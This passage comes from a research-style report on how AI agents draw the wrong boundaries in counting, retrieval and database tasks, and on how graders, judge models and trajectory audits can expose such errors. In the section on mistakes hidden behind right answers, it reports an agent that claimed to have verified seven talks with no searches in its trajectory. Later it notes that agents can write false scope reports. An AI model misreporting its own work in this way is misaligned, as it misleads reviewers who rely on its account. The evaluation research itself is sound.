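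The suggestion is plausible, but its first step alone would help with only some of the failures. A list of tabs would have included BreakClauses, and a list of embedded objects would have included the cabinet diagram. Neither list would have helped much with the data dictionary, because the missing codes were in material the agent had already found. Three of the five missing codes had "HOUSB" in their names, so one more text search for those letters would have raised recall from 3/8 to at least 6/8.

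Two related experiments offer some support, though neither shows that listing objects makes an agent open them. In Roig's study, telling the agent to inspect the database's structure first was part of a change that greatly improved DeepSeek V3.1's results. Haiku's plan also named the likely input files before work began, but it didn't list everything in them.

Looking at more material also has drawbacks. The largest workbook in GDP.xlsx has 60 worksheets, and the price column that misled DeepSeek V3.1 came from a table it didn't need. Extra documentation led Sonnet to exceed its step limit and fail a DiscRun-Bench task it had previously passed. Listing names and sizes takes little work, so it makes sense to list everything and then read only what could affect the answer. But an agent can't always judge relevance from a name, since a tab called "Notes" may contain the rule that determines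 the answer.

An agent can check the precision of a list by examining each item, but it can't check recall this way because the items it missed aren't on the list. For a single file, it can usually get around this by testing every row and page instead of searching for likely matches, then confirming that the number it tested equals the number in the file. If the numbers match, the agent has looked everywhere, but its selection rule may still be wrong.

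When the material is too large for that, two different searches give a rough estimate of the total number of items. Suppose the first finds 6 items and the second finds 4, 3 of which the first had also found. The second search found half of the first one's items, so if the two are independent, it probably found about half of all the items. The estimated total is 4 ÷ ½ = 8. Together the searches found 7, so one is probably still missing. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same items, which is likely when one model writes both queries or both use the same incomplete index.

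## Grading answers so that scope errors show

An agent can only estimate whether its list is complete, but a benchmark's grader can check, because someone has worked out the answer in advance. Many graders, however, only compare one final number with the reference answer and record a pass or a fail.

A failing grade doesn't show what went wrong. An agent that answers 15 in the table-counting example may have counted the two-page table twice, which is a scope error, or it may have found the right 14 tables and miscounted them, which is not. A passing grade can also hide scope errors, because an agent that misses the boxed table and counts the two-page table twice still answers 14.

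Database benchmarks have the same problem. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about how many male patients tested between 1995 and 1997 and later diagnosed with Behçet's disease did not stay in hospital. One query counts examinations and another counts distinct patients. Both return 2 on the test database because no patient has two matching examinations. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) adds that sparse test data makes such coincidences more likely, since many wrong queries then return an empty result.

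### Inputs that tell boundaries apart

One remedy is to test on data where a wrong boundary changes the answer. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) developed a systematic way to do this in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*. They generated "neighbours" of the reference query that each differ from it in one respect, such as replacing "age at least 34" with "age over 34", changing 34 to 33, or dropping a condition. The average reference query had 94 neighbours.

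A program then created random databases, adding values equal or close to those in the query. It kept a database only if the reference and some neighbour returned different results on it, and no earlier database had already separated those two. To separate "at least 34" from all its neighbours, the kept databases need people younger than 34, older than 34 and exactly 34.

Zhong and colleagues tried this on Spider, a benchmark of fairly simple database questions. On a single database, 5% of the neighbours gave the same result as their references. Fewer than 1% did so on all of 1,000 random databases, and some of those meant the same as the reference. The neighbours are artificial variants, and some change the operation, so the 5% isn't a rate of undetected scope errors in real answers.

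Newer methods search more directly for data that exposes errors. SpotIt uses a solver, a program that looks for values that meet logical conditions, to find a small database on which two queries give different results. Klopfenstein and colleagues applied it to ten systems' queries that had already passed the ordinary test on BIRD. Measured accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and the top-ranked system dropped to third. Allowing more than three rows per table exposed few more differences, which suggests that a good test input can be very small.

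The fall in accuracy overstates how often the systems were wrong. The team inspected 50 of the differences for the top-ranked system and attributed only 26% to errors in its query, 10% to ambiguous questions, and more than half to errors in the reference query. The ten systems also date from 2025 or earlier.

Both methods build their test data from a reference query. *SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) instead has a language model write a test database from the question and the table structure alone. The reference query still determines the correct result, but a system must match that result on both the original and the new database. On 135 Spider 2.0 questions, GPT-5.4 matched on 40.0% with the original database alone and on 25.9% to 29.6% with both, depending on which model wrote the new data. The new databases aren't always informative, because for about a fifth of these questions the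 reference query returned nothing on them, as many wrong queries would too.

It is important to create the database and run the queries on it. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports that a language model wrongly rejected around 32% of correct queries when it only imagined a database that might expose an error.

The same principle works for documents. In the table-counting report, the two mistakes cancel only because each changes the total by one. If the long table runs over three pages, splitting it adds two:

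| Mistakes in the count | Total with a two-page table | Total with a three-page table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 14 |
| Boxed table missed | 13 | 13 |
| Long table counted once per page | 15 | 16 |
| Boxed table missed, long table counted per page | 14 | 15 |
| Appendices included | 23 | 23 |
| Appendices included, boxed table missed | 22 | 22 |
| Appendices included, long table counted per page | 24 | 25 |
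| All three mistakes | 23 | 24 |

In the last column, every combination gives a different total. Sums can make the error even clearer. If the intended invoices add up to $5,000, the cancelled ones to $300 and last year's to $20, an answer of $5,320 suggests that the agent included both unwanted groups. Such designs separate only the mistakes that the test's author thought of.

### Matching an answer to candidate boundaries

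A grader who can't change the input can compute the answer under each plausible boundary and see which one the agent gave. For the original report, the candidates might be 14 for the body, 23 for the whole file, 13 without the boxed table and 15 with the two-page table counted twice. If the agent answers 23, it most likely included the appendices.

A match is stronger evidence of a scope error when other mistakes are less likely to produce the same number. An agent that found the right 14 tables is unlikely to miscount them as 23 but could easily count 15. Suppose agents count the long table twice in 6% of runs and miscount 14 as 15 in 3%. If nothing else produces a 15, only two-thirds of the 15s come from a scope error. A match on a sum such as $48,213.77 is much stronger evidence, because few other mistakes would produce exactly that figure.

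Even when an answer convincingly matches a candidate, you can't tell from the match how the agent got the boundary wrong. An agent that answers 23 may have lost the instruction to exclude the appendices, or remembered it but written a filter that let every appendix through. It may also have copied the number from a list of tables at the front of the report. An agent that answers 14 may still have counted the wrong set of tables. If the answer matches no candidate, the agent may have made an arithmetic mistake or used a boundary that nobody listed, such as the body plus a three-table annex, which gives 17.

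Different readings of a question also often give the same answer in practice. Xu and colleagues ran ambiguous BIRD questions under both readings, and the answers matched for 77% of them, so those answers couldn't have shown which reading an agent took.

Matching is therefore most useful for sorting many failures. If 40 of 100 failed runs return 23, whoever maintains the agent should look first at how it handles the exclusion.

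### Completeness and exclusivity

A grader learns much more if the agent has to list the items it used. The grader can check that list the way the benchmark GDP.xlsx checks answers, using criteria that an answer either meets or fails. The benchmark's rubrics contain 791 of these criteria.

Of these, 97 are completeness criteria, which require every item of a set (100% recall), and 72 are exclusivity criteria, which forbid any item outside it (100% precision). An answer that meets both contains exactly the intended set. Both kinds appear in 39 of the 70 tasks. Nine other tasks have only completeness criteria, and one has only exclusivity criteria.

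Most of the other criteria are affirmative criteria (357), conditional criteria (124) or prohibitions (140). Affirmative criteria require a particular fact or value. Conditional criteria check the details of any item the answer includes, such as the dates of a listed tenancy. Prohibitions each rule out a plausible error, such as counting a lease break whose notice deadline has passed. Some prohibitions therefore test for a candidate boundary, but they catch only the errors that the rubric's author foresaw, whereas an exclusivity criterion catches any extra item.

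The data-dictionary task, which asked for the codes for housebound patients and those with arthritis, shows how the forms work together. GPT-6 Astra's answer, with only three of the eight housebound codes, fared as follows:

| What the answer should state | Form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only correct housebound codes | Exclusivity | Met |
| All eight housebound codes | Completeness | Failed |
| The correct value for all the housebound codes | Completeness | Failed |
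| That the baseline form has no arthritis field | Affirmative | Failed |
| Only correct arthritis fields | Exclusivity | Met |
| All the arthritis fields | Completeness | Met |
| The arthritis value for both fields | Affirmative | Met |

The three housebound codes had perfect precision, but so would a single correct code, because missing codes don't affect precision. A researcher who selected patients with these three codes could miss everyone recorded only under the other five, and she couldn't tell from the list that any codes were missing.

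Conversely, an answer that listed every code in the dictionary would meet the requirement for all eight housebound codes but fail both exclusivity criteria. Grading the criteria separately therefore distinguishes under-inclusion from over-inclusion, which a single pass or fail can't do.

The criteria are less suitable for measuring the size of the error. GPT-6 Astra met four of the seven, or 57%. It failed two of the other three because its answer left out five of the eight codes, along with their values. An answer missing only one code would have failed the same two. Precision and recall measure the size of the error better. The GDP.xlsx ranking ignores partial scores.

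To grade for scope errors, the grader needs a list of the items the agent included. If the task asks only how many tables a report contains, the grader can't check which ones the agent counted. Asking for the page and title of each table would solve this, but it changes the task slightly because an agent that has to write a list may count more carefully.

### When the reference is wrong

Completeness and exclusivity criteria are only as reliable as the reference they are based on, which can itself contain a scope error. In another of SpotIt's examples, the question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal result on a certain blood test. The database records normal results as "-" or "+-", but the reference query mistakenly excluded only "-", so it also selected patients with "+-". The error stayed hidden because, on the test database, the query still returned the same birth date as a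 correct one.

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) proposes a way to find such faults. The benchmark has 41 families of electrical engineering tasks, and a program checks each solution by recalculating the physical quantities. If every agent fails a task in the same way, Trashchenkov treats the failure as a possible defect in the task or the evaluator until someone has inspected it. If they fail in different ways, he attributes the failures to the agents.

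During construction, this rule exposed field descriptions that didn't match the value the evaluator expected, tasks that relied on unstated conventions, and comparisons so strict that they rejected acceptable answers. In each case, the agents recovered after Trashchenkov corrected the specification. He doesn't report how many defects there were or how much the scores rose.

In June 2026, he tested three agents: Codex with GPT-5.5, Cursor with Composer 2.5 and OpenCode with a free version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. One task was to locate a fault in a power network using customer complaints and readings from devices that detect whether a fault current has passed them. All three agents named the same section of the network, which fitted both kinds of evidence. The evaluator required a different section, which contradicted the device readings.

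The evaluator wrongly treated the point just beyond the faulty section as part of the current's path, so its expected results had a device there registering a current that would never reach it. This error resembles the endpoint mistakes that agents make when they turn "between" into a filter. The benchmark's checks had missed it because the program that produced the reference solution used the same buggy function as the evaluator, so their results always matched.

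A shared failure doesn't always mean the task is defective. All three agents also failed a task on scheduling electric-vehicle batteries in the same way, and Trashchenkov confirmed this was a real gap in their ability.

The rule also depends on strong agents, as he acknowledges. If three agents each fail 5% of tasks independently, all three fail the same task about once in 8,000. If each fails 80%, all three fail together on about half of all tasks. Requiring them to fail in the same way helps, but agents with similar training may well make the same mistake. On a benchmark as hard as GDP.xlsx, a shared failure alone would be weak evidence about the task.

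Klopfenstein and colleagues' results support the rule in another field. On 36 BIRD questions, all ten systems passed the ordinary test, but SpotIt showed that their queries differed from the reference. The reference was faulty in 31 of these cases, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the systems were wrong in only 2. Bad references are also a problem outside shared failures, since Yang and colleagues attributed 42 of the 148 TallyMem errors they examined to the reference answer or the grader.

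### Whether a judge shares the agent's misreading

A language model often judges text answers. If it interprets the request as the agent did, it may approve an answer based on the same wrong data. Suppose an agent counts the annex as part of the body and answers 17. A judge that has only the request and the report could make the same choice and mark 17 as correct.

The available studies of shared errors don't test this case, but they give reason to expect it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The team then used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. Models less accurate than the judge scored too high, because any mistake they shared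 with it was marked correct. The models are older, and with only three wrong options per question, their wrong answers had little room to differ.

Newer judges also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The following formula converts such overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

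n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the three models, ρ was 0.56, so they provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open models had a ρ of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding a judge from another company therefore protects less than it seems to.

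*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) is the study closest to rubric grading. It examines Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. The researchers gave three language-model judges 84 of the cases that Jev got wrong most confidently. The judges repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. With a second classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

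Possible causes include an overly literal reading of scope and negation, unstated rating conventions, and similar training. Rao and Callison-Burch say they can't separate these causes with their data. Some of the supposed errors are also debatable, since the raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 cases that several people had rated.

None of these experiments compares a judge with an agent that has chosen the wrong scope, so they give reason to suspect shared mistakes but don't show how often judges miss scope errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, raises the related concern that judges sometimes misinterpret terms in a prompt or even change the definition of the task.

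A grader can reduce the risk by defining the scope in the rubric instead of leaving it to the judge. In GDP.xlsx, the rubric lists the eight housebound codes, so the judge only has to compare the answer with that list. The judge may open the workbook and run code to check a claim, but it may not do the task itself. A script could compare exact codes without a judge. Neither method helps if the rubric's author defined the scope incorrectly.

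This protection is usually missing in everyday use. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that questions from real users arrive without a reference query. A judge then has to interpret the request on its own, which is when a shared misreading would do the most harm.

### What a colleague would expect

Graders also have to decide whether an agent should meet expectations that aren't stated in the request. The data-dictionary request was only for codes and values, but the rubric required the agent to report that the baseline form has no arthritis field.

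Garre et al. grade what a colleague would expect beyond the literal request. In 14 of the 70 tasks, the agent has to notice that a figure in the request is wrong or that the file can't answer part of the request. A researcher who isn't told about the missing field may plan a comparison with baseline data that doesn't exist. Literal grading would also accept 23 as an answer to the editor who never mentioned that her office leaves out appendices, although the number is useless to her.

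The objection is that the agent may fail for not knowing something it had no way to find out. Trashchenkov treats unstated conventions as defects in the task and corrects them. Klopfenstein and colleagues warn that a single reference answer can unfairly penalise a system when a question has several valid readings. Coworkers can also disagree about what to count. In the Behçet's disease example, someone studying the hospital's workload would want the number of examinations, while someone studying the disease would want the number of patients.

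The two sides partly measure different things. Trashchenkov wants to know whether an agent can solve an engineering problem, and a hidden convention gets in the way. Garre and colleagues want to know whether a professional could rely on the answer, so recognising what she needs is part of the agent's task.

A fair rule for scope errors would be to require an unstated boundary only if the agent could have discovered it. The arthritis criterion passes this test because the dictionary shows which forms have the field. The question about Behçet's disease doesn't, because neither its wording nor the results of the two queries show which count the asker wanted. A grader should accept either count, preferably with a statement of what the agent counted.

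One way to test whether professionals share a convention is to ask several of them to do the task before they see the reference. If they all draw the same boundary, it is reasonable for the grader to require it. GDP.xlsx put each task through three rounds of review, which covered the request, the criteria and the author's expected reasoning. That should catch many mistakes, but reviewers who have read the author's reasoning may accept a boundary they wouldn't have drawn themselves.

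## Finding where in a run the boundary went wrong

A grader can establish that an agent counted 23 tables instead of 14, but whoever has to fix the agent also needs to know at which step it included the appendices, and that step may come long before the answer. Suppose the agent lists every table in the file at its third step and writes "23 tables found" in its notes. Over the next ten steps it correctly looks for duplicates, sorts the tables by chapter and checks its addition, then answers 23. The early count has become an inherited premise, a claim that later steps reuse without checking it again. A reviewer who sees the search for duplicates and the checked addition may even trust the 23 more, although neither tested whether the appendices belonged in the count.

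Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, review 27 papers on agent failures and describe a "no-recovery bottleneck" in long tasks. Once an agent accepts a wrong intermediate result, most current designs have little ability to notice it and go back. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) adds that someone who inspects only the last few steps of a run can miss the cause of a failure.

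### Marking errors inside a run

Wang and colleagues looked for such causes in runs by deep research agents. They gave 465 tasks from three benchmarks (GAIA, XBench and BrowseComp) to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all models from 2025. They ran each model on every task in two agent frameworks, which produced 2,790 trajectories.

The team divided every trajectory into spans, sequences of steps with one local aim, such as finding candidates or checking a source. An error span is one that introduces, relies on, amplifies or finalises a wrong or unsupported judgement that affects the answer. A failed search, a tentative guess or a mistake that the agent later corrects doesn't count by itself. Two language models from different developers proposed error spans, and two human experts from a pool of seven then checked the proposals against the full trajectory. Each of the seven spent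 more than 300 hours on the work.

Every span also got a label for its stage, such as retrieval or decision, and every error span got exactly one of 18 fault types, including "candidate scope error". The team derived these types from the error spans. Three language models wrote free-form explanations of what was wrong with each one, a clustering procedure condensed 4,631 short reasons into draft types, and the researchers revised the result by hand.

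The paper illustrates it with a question about a still life by Janet Fish. The agent had to name the fruits in the painting that were also on an ocean liner's breakfast menu in October 1949, and the correct answer was pears and bananas. The agent found a transcript that mentioned watermelon, pears and lemons, and took this partial description for a complete list. Because that list lacked bananas, comparing it with the menu could not give the right answer.

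The agent could have recovered when it later searched for the arrangement of "pears and bananas" in the painting, because that phrase conflicted with its own list. Instead of checking the list, it declared that the painting contained no bananas and that the question had probably confused it with another work. The experts marked the incomplete list as a candidate scope error and the denial, three spans later, as an unsupported commitment. Someone who read only the end of the run could take the denial for the whole mistake.

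### Rarer than missing evidence, but more serious

Candidate scope errors clustered in the retrieval stage. They were less common than evidence gaps, in which the agent has too little support for a claim, but the runs that contained them were more likely to fail. Wang and colleagues show these comparisons in charts and do not give an exact frequency or failure rate for scope errors in the text.

Scope errors could plausibly cause more failures, because an agent that keeps working from a set without the right item can't find it there, while a claim made without enough evidence can still be true. But the association doesn't prove this, since scope errors may be more common on harder tasks.

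Experts marked 2.9% of retrieval spans as errors, compared with 60.5% of decision spans and 51.8% of the spans in which the agent wrote its final answer. The labelling rule keeps the retrieval rate low, because it counts a search that is too narrow as exploration until the agent commits to a conclusion based on it. The rates therefore don't show that agents search well and decide badly. Checking retrieval spans at random is inefficient because few of them are marked as errors, so it would be better to look for the spans in which the agent first treats a list as complete.

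A right answer is weak evidence that the run was sound. In total, 67.7% of runs had at least one error span, including 97.3% of failed runs and 36.9% of successful ones, so more than a quarter of the runs with an error still ended in the right answer. In one of these, the agent had to identify an essay by a historian who had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad. It named the right essay and claimed to have verified all seven talks, but the trajectory contained no searches to support this. This was an evidence fault rather than a scope error, and a grader who saw only the essay's title could not have found it.

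### DRIFT: auditing claims instead of steps

Wang and colleagues also built DRIFT, a method in which a language model audits a finished run. The model receives the question and the text of the spans in order, but not the reference answer.

It begins with a claim ledger, a list of the beliefs the answer depends on. For each claim, the model notes where the agent introduced it, where it first affected later work, which spans reused it, and whether the agent treated it as tentative or settled. In the painting run, the ledger would contain the claim, introduced in the fourth span, that the fruits are watermelon, pears and lemons.

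A support check then compares each claim with the evidence in the run and rates the support as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. Support for the fruit list would probably be rated weak, because a transcript that mentions three fruits doesn't establish that there are only three. Doubtful claims go to more specialised checks, such as checking calculations or how much a search covered.

In the last step, dependency tracing, the model follows each doubtful claim through the spans that used it. It marks a span as an error only if the agent committed to the claim there, reused it or built the answer on it. If the agent had dropped its fruit list after finding a better source, DRIFT should mark nothing.

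To test the method, the researchers selected 1,000 of the runs with errors, 600 easy and 400 hard, with about 12 spans each. This set is the benchmark TELBench. They compared DRIFT with plain prompting, in which a model reads the whole run once and names the error spans. F1 combines precision and recall over the error spans, and first-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the method correctly identified the earliest one. The table gives both in per cent, with plain prompting before the arrow and DRIFT after it:

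| Model doing the audit | F1, easy | F1, hard | First error, easy | First error, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9 → 57.8 | 17.3 → 39.6 | 16.0 → 34.5 | 1.8 → 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1 → 58.5 | 30.7 → 43.5 | 21.5 → 29.8 | 5.0 → 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.0 → 60.0 | 18.7 → 47.3 | 15.7 → 32.2 | 4.8 → 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.4 → 52.9 | 27.4 → 41.6 | 20.5 → 27.2 | 8.5 → 9.0 |

Only F1 improved by as much as 30 percentage points, although the paper's abstract claims improvements of up to that size on both measures. The largest gain in first-error accuracy was 18.5 points, on easy runs. Over all 1,000 runs, the best model with DRIFT found the first error 24.1% of the time.

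One of the paper's cases shows why the first error is hard to find. An agent looking for a particular snooker match settled on a 2021 final before checking all the conditions. It later used the winner's career to satisfy a condition about the loser. Most of the simpler auditing methods detected the confusion of winner and loser, which is a contradiction within one span. They missed the premature choice of match, which looked like a reasonable guess at the time. An early choice of boundary often looks reasonable in the same way.

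These scores may be higher than everyday use would produce. Every run in the test contained an error, and the team kept only runs whose own record was enough to prove it. In practice, a reviewer doesn't know whether a run contains an error. The scores also combine all 18 fault types, and DRIFT improved most on evidence and constraint errors, so its overall F1 doesn't measure how well it finds a wrong boundary. DRIFT also used 1.6 to 4.7 times as many tokens as plain prompting, depending on the model.

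### Which step to blame

People who label runs also need a rule for choosing among several faulty steps. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) selects the earliest step that introduces a decisive error no later step repairs, and it ignores steps that only carry the error forward. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) also requires that the run could have succeeded without that error. Both rules select the third step of the table-counting run, where the agent listed the whole file.

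LongRCA Bench also has a rule for delegated work, where scope errors can easily arise. If a managing agent tells a helper to "count every table in the file" and the helper does so, the error is in the instruction. If the managing agent asks for only the tables in the body and the helper counts them all, the error is in the helper's step.

*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) has a model read the same run several times. On the third reading, the model may change its verdict only to an earlier cause, and only if it can support the change with an exact quotation. This should make the model less likely to blame the most visible mistake, but it can't correct a verdict that is already too early.

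Some disagreement about where a run went wrong will remain. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that labels for the decisive step are often ambiguous as well as expensive. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several judge models received the final response and the correct answer from the same runs but disagreed about the detailed cause of failure.

### One error under many labels

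Published studies of agent failures can't be combined to show how common scope errors are, because they count different things and use different labels.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied systems in which several agents work together. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes, based on more than 200 traces (records of runs). Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, labelled 841 errors in 148 traces from research and coding agents. Albayaydh and colleagues collected more than 60 error categories from their 27 papers and grouped them into six clusters, none of which is specifically about scope. The table-counting error could end up in any of these places:

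| Source | What it counts | Possible labels for the answer 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Error spans, with one fault each | Candidate scope error; omitted constraint check; relaxed constraint |
| Cemri and colleagues | Occurrences of a failure mode | Disobeyed task specification; lost conversation history; mismatch between reasoning and action |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Single errors, on average 5.7 per trace | Instruction non-compliance; context handling failure; misread tool output |
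| Albayaydh and colleagues | Categories named in other papers | Wrong tool parameters; failed constraint; decline over long runs |

The right label depends on why the agent included the appendices. In MAST, losing the instruction to exclude them along with earlier messages is a different failure mode from planning to count only the body and then passing the whole file to the script. If the request never stated the boundary, the mode could be a failure to ask for clarification. A count of candidate scope errors would therefore miss some errors that fit this report's definition, even in Wang and colleagues' scheme.

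The categories also contain much that is unrelated to scope. In Cemri and colleagues' example of a disobeyed specification, they asked a multi-agent system to write a word game without a fixed word list, and it wrote one with a fixed list. The system ignored an explicit instruction, but it didn't apply an operation to the wrong set of items.

The unit of counting matters just as much. Suppose an agent includes the appendices in one span, relies on the list in two others and gives the answer in a fourth. That can be four error spans under Wang and colleagues' definition, but it is one root cause under the rule in LongRCA Bench.

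The same taxonomy, MAST, can produce very different shares for the same type of failure. Failures to ask for clarification make up 11.65% of all failures in one of Cemri and colleagues' diagrams and 2.09% in another. Disobeyed specifications make up 10.98% in the first and 15.2% in the second. The two diagrams may cover different sets of runs. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies MAST only to failed runs and gives each one a single main failure mode. One of its two dominant errors is that an agent ignores another agent's input, which accounts for only 0.17% of failures in Cemri and colleagues' main results. The agents in *Ask Your Advisor* consult stronger models, so they had more opportunities to make this error.

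Adding up the figures would also count some runs twice, because Albayaydh and colleagues repeat MAST's shares without rechecking them. Deshpande and colleagues' figures reflect the extra restrictions, such as limits on output length, that they placed on their coding agent to provoke errors. Formatting errors and ignored instructions together make up 42% of their total.

A study can also be too small to reveal a rare type of error. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested this with 3,211 failed runs and 26 detailed labels. A random sample of 50 runs contained about 81% of the labels, but reaching 99% took 2,000 runs. Two hundred traces may have been too few for a separate scope category to emerge, even if scope errors occurred.

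A clear shared definition would make new counts comparable. In Cemri and colleagues' study, three annotators first labelled the same five traces and agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). After revising the definitions, they reached 0.92 on five new traces. The samples were tiny, but people could probably learn to label scope errors consistently too.

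### Checking the scope of a single answer

Few people who receive an answer will read the whole trajectory or run a tool like DRIFT. They can more easily check a scope report, a shorter document that lists what the agent included, what it excluded and why, and what it didn't read. For the table-counting task, the report would give the page and title of each of the 14 included and 9 excluded tables, and show that the agent read every page.

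A reconciliation then tests whether the numbers fit together:

included + excluded + unread = found

For a correct answer, that is 14 + 9 + 0 = 23. The total has to come from a separate source, such as a list of tables at the front of the report or a count by a different program. If the agent gets it by adding the other three numbers, the equation always balances.

The next table assumes that a separate count correctly found 23 tables:

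| What the agent did | Included + excluded + unread | Balances? | Clue in the scope report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted the appendices | 23 + 0 + 0 = 23 | Yes | Nothing excluded |
| Missed the boxed table | 13 + 9 + 0 = 22 | No | One title missing |
| Counted the two-page table twice | 15 + 9 + 0 = 24 | No | Same title on two pages |
| Made both of these last two mistakes | 14 + 9 + 0 = 23 | Yes | One title missing, another repeated |
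| Swapped a body table for an appendix table | 14 + 9 + 0 = 23 | Yes | An appendix page among the included |

The reconciliation catches items that disappeared or appeared twice, as long as the mistakes don't cancel. It can't catch a wrong boundary, because moving an item from "excluded" to "included" leaves the sum unchanged. The original error, in which the agent counted all 23 tables, would therefore pass. A reader who knows that the report has appendices would spot that error immediately in the scope report.

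Both checks fail if the separate count misses the same items as the agent. A program that can't detect the table in the text box would count 22 tables, and the second row would balance. An agent also can't count the tables on pages it never opened, so it should report unread pages or worksheets as well as any items it knows about but didn't examine.

Nobody will check all 200 invoices on a long list of exclusions, so a reviewer has to check a random sample instead. If the agent wrongly excluded 20 of the 200, a sample of 20 will include at least one mistake about nine times in ten, but if the agent wrongly excluded only two, the sample will probably miss both.

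Reconciliation works only when someone can establish the size of the collection, so it works for a workbook but not for an open web search. No total was available for the fruits in Janet Fish's painting, so reconciliation could not have checked that list. A scope report would still have helped if it had given the transcript as the list's only source, because a reviewer could then have asked whether the transcript was meant to be complete.

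An agent can also write a false scope report, as the agent in the essay run did when it claimed to have verified the seven talks. It is safer to have software compile the list from the tool calls, so that "read" means that a tool returned the page. TallyMem does something similar when it passes on its filters and the matching step numbers. A reader can use such a log to identify pages the agent never opened, but not to tell whether the model gave any weight to the pages it did open.

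Evidence from related checks is mixed. Cemri and colleagues found that the checking agents in multi-agent systems often ran only superficial tests, such as whether a program compiled. When they added a check against the task's overall aims to one system, its success rate on programming tasks rose by 15.6 percentage points. In Chen and Arifuzzaman's routine, however, checking and retrying contributed little. Neither experiment tested a scope report or a reconciliation. A direct test would give reviewers the same answers with and without the report or reconciliation, and count the wrong boundaries they found and the correct answers they rejected.

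## Writing the boundary into the task

A scope report helps only a reviewer who knows where the boundary should be. If the request states the boundary, she can compare the two line by line, and the agent has less to guess in the first place. A full boundary statement covers six things:

- the source and its version
- what counts as one item
- the inclusion rule
- the exclusions
- the edge cases, such as endpoints, zeros, duplicates, and hidden or continued items
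- what to do with an item that these rules don't settle

In the earlier notation, the source determines the range I, and most of the rest defines the selection rule φ. None of it specifies the operation g to perform on the selected items, so g needs its own instruction.

Edge cases take the most thought, because the requester has to foresee them. Someone who wants the total of January's invoices should say whether to include 31 January and hidden rows, whether an invoice with a blank status counts as live, and whether an invoice listed on two worksheets counts once. If she wants a total for each salesperson, she should also say whether to list people who sold nothing.

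### The table count, rewritten

The original request, "How many tables does the report contain, excluding the appendices?", has ten words. A version with all six parts has nearly a hundred:

> Count only the tables in the body of the 2026 edition of the report, on pages 5 to 80 of report-2026-final.pdf. Leave out both appendices, headed "Appendix A" and "B. Survey data". A table is any block of data in rows and columns, with or without a caption, including one in a text box. Count a table that continues on the next page as one table. If you can't tell whether something is a table, leave it out of the total and list it separately. Give the page and title of every table you counted.

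Each line rules out a particular wrong answer:

| What the line adds | Wrong answer it rules out |
|---|---|
| Edition and file name | The total for last year's edition |
| Text boxes and missing captions | 13, without the boxed table |
| Continued tables | 15, with the two-page table counted twice |
| Page range | 23, for the whole file |
| Headings of both appendices | 18, from a script that skips only headings beginning with "Appendix" |
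| Unclear items | A total that hides a guess |
| List of pages and titles | An unexplained 14, in which two mistakes may have cancelled |

The page range and the headings mark the same boundary so that the agent can check one against the other. The page printed as 80 may be the 92nd page of the PDF, because the cover and contents pages are often unnumbered or numbered separately. An agent that stopped at the 80th page of the file would miss the end of the body, but it could notice the mistake because it hadn't reached "Appendix A".

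An agent can still give an answer that contradicts the request. If its software never extracts the text box, the agent will answer 13 no matter how well the request defines a table.

Only some of these lines resemble anything that researchers have tried on agents. Naming the exact target made the largest difference in Ji and colleagues' experiment, though their agents were changing systems rather than counting. Trashchenkov's agents recovered once he corrected the unstated conventions in his engineering tasks. The closest tests of an edge-case line are the rules about missing companies in KAMI and changes of state in TallyMem. Results improved with both, but neither test isolated the rule's effect.

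Nobody seems to have compared a complete boundary statement with a short request on the same files. A researcher could use the table count as a simple test, giving each version to the same agent a hundred times and recording how often it answered 13, 15, 18 or 23.

### Two models from medical research

Medical researchers have long had to state exactly which people or studies a result covers, and two of their standards are useful models. The first is E9(R1), a 2019 addendum to a guideline on clinical trial statistics from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common rules for testing medicines. The second is PRISMA 2020, a 27-item checklist for reporting systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question.

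Under E9(R1), researchers should define an estimand, a precise description of the treatment effect they want to estimate. An estimand has five attributes: the treatments compared, the population, the variable measured for each patient, the handling of intercurrent events, and the summary that compares the groups. Intercurrent events, such as a patient stopping the drug or dying, happen after treatment begins and affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist.

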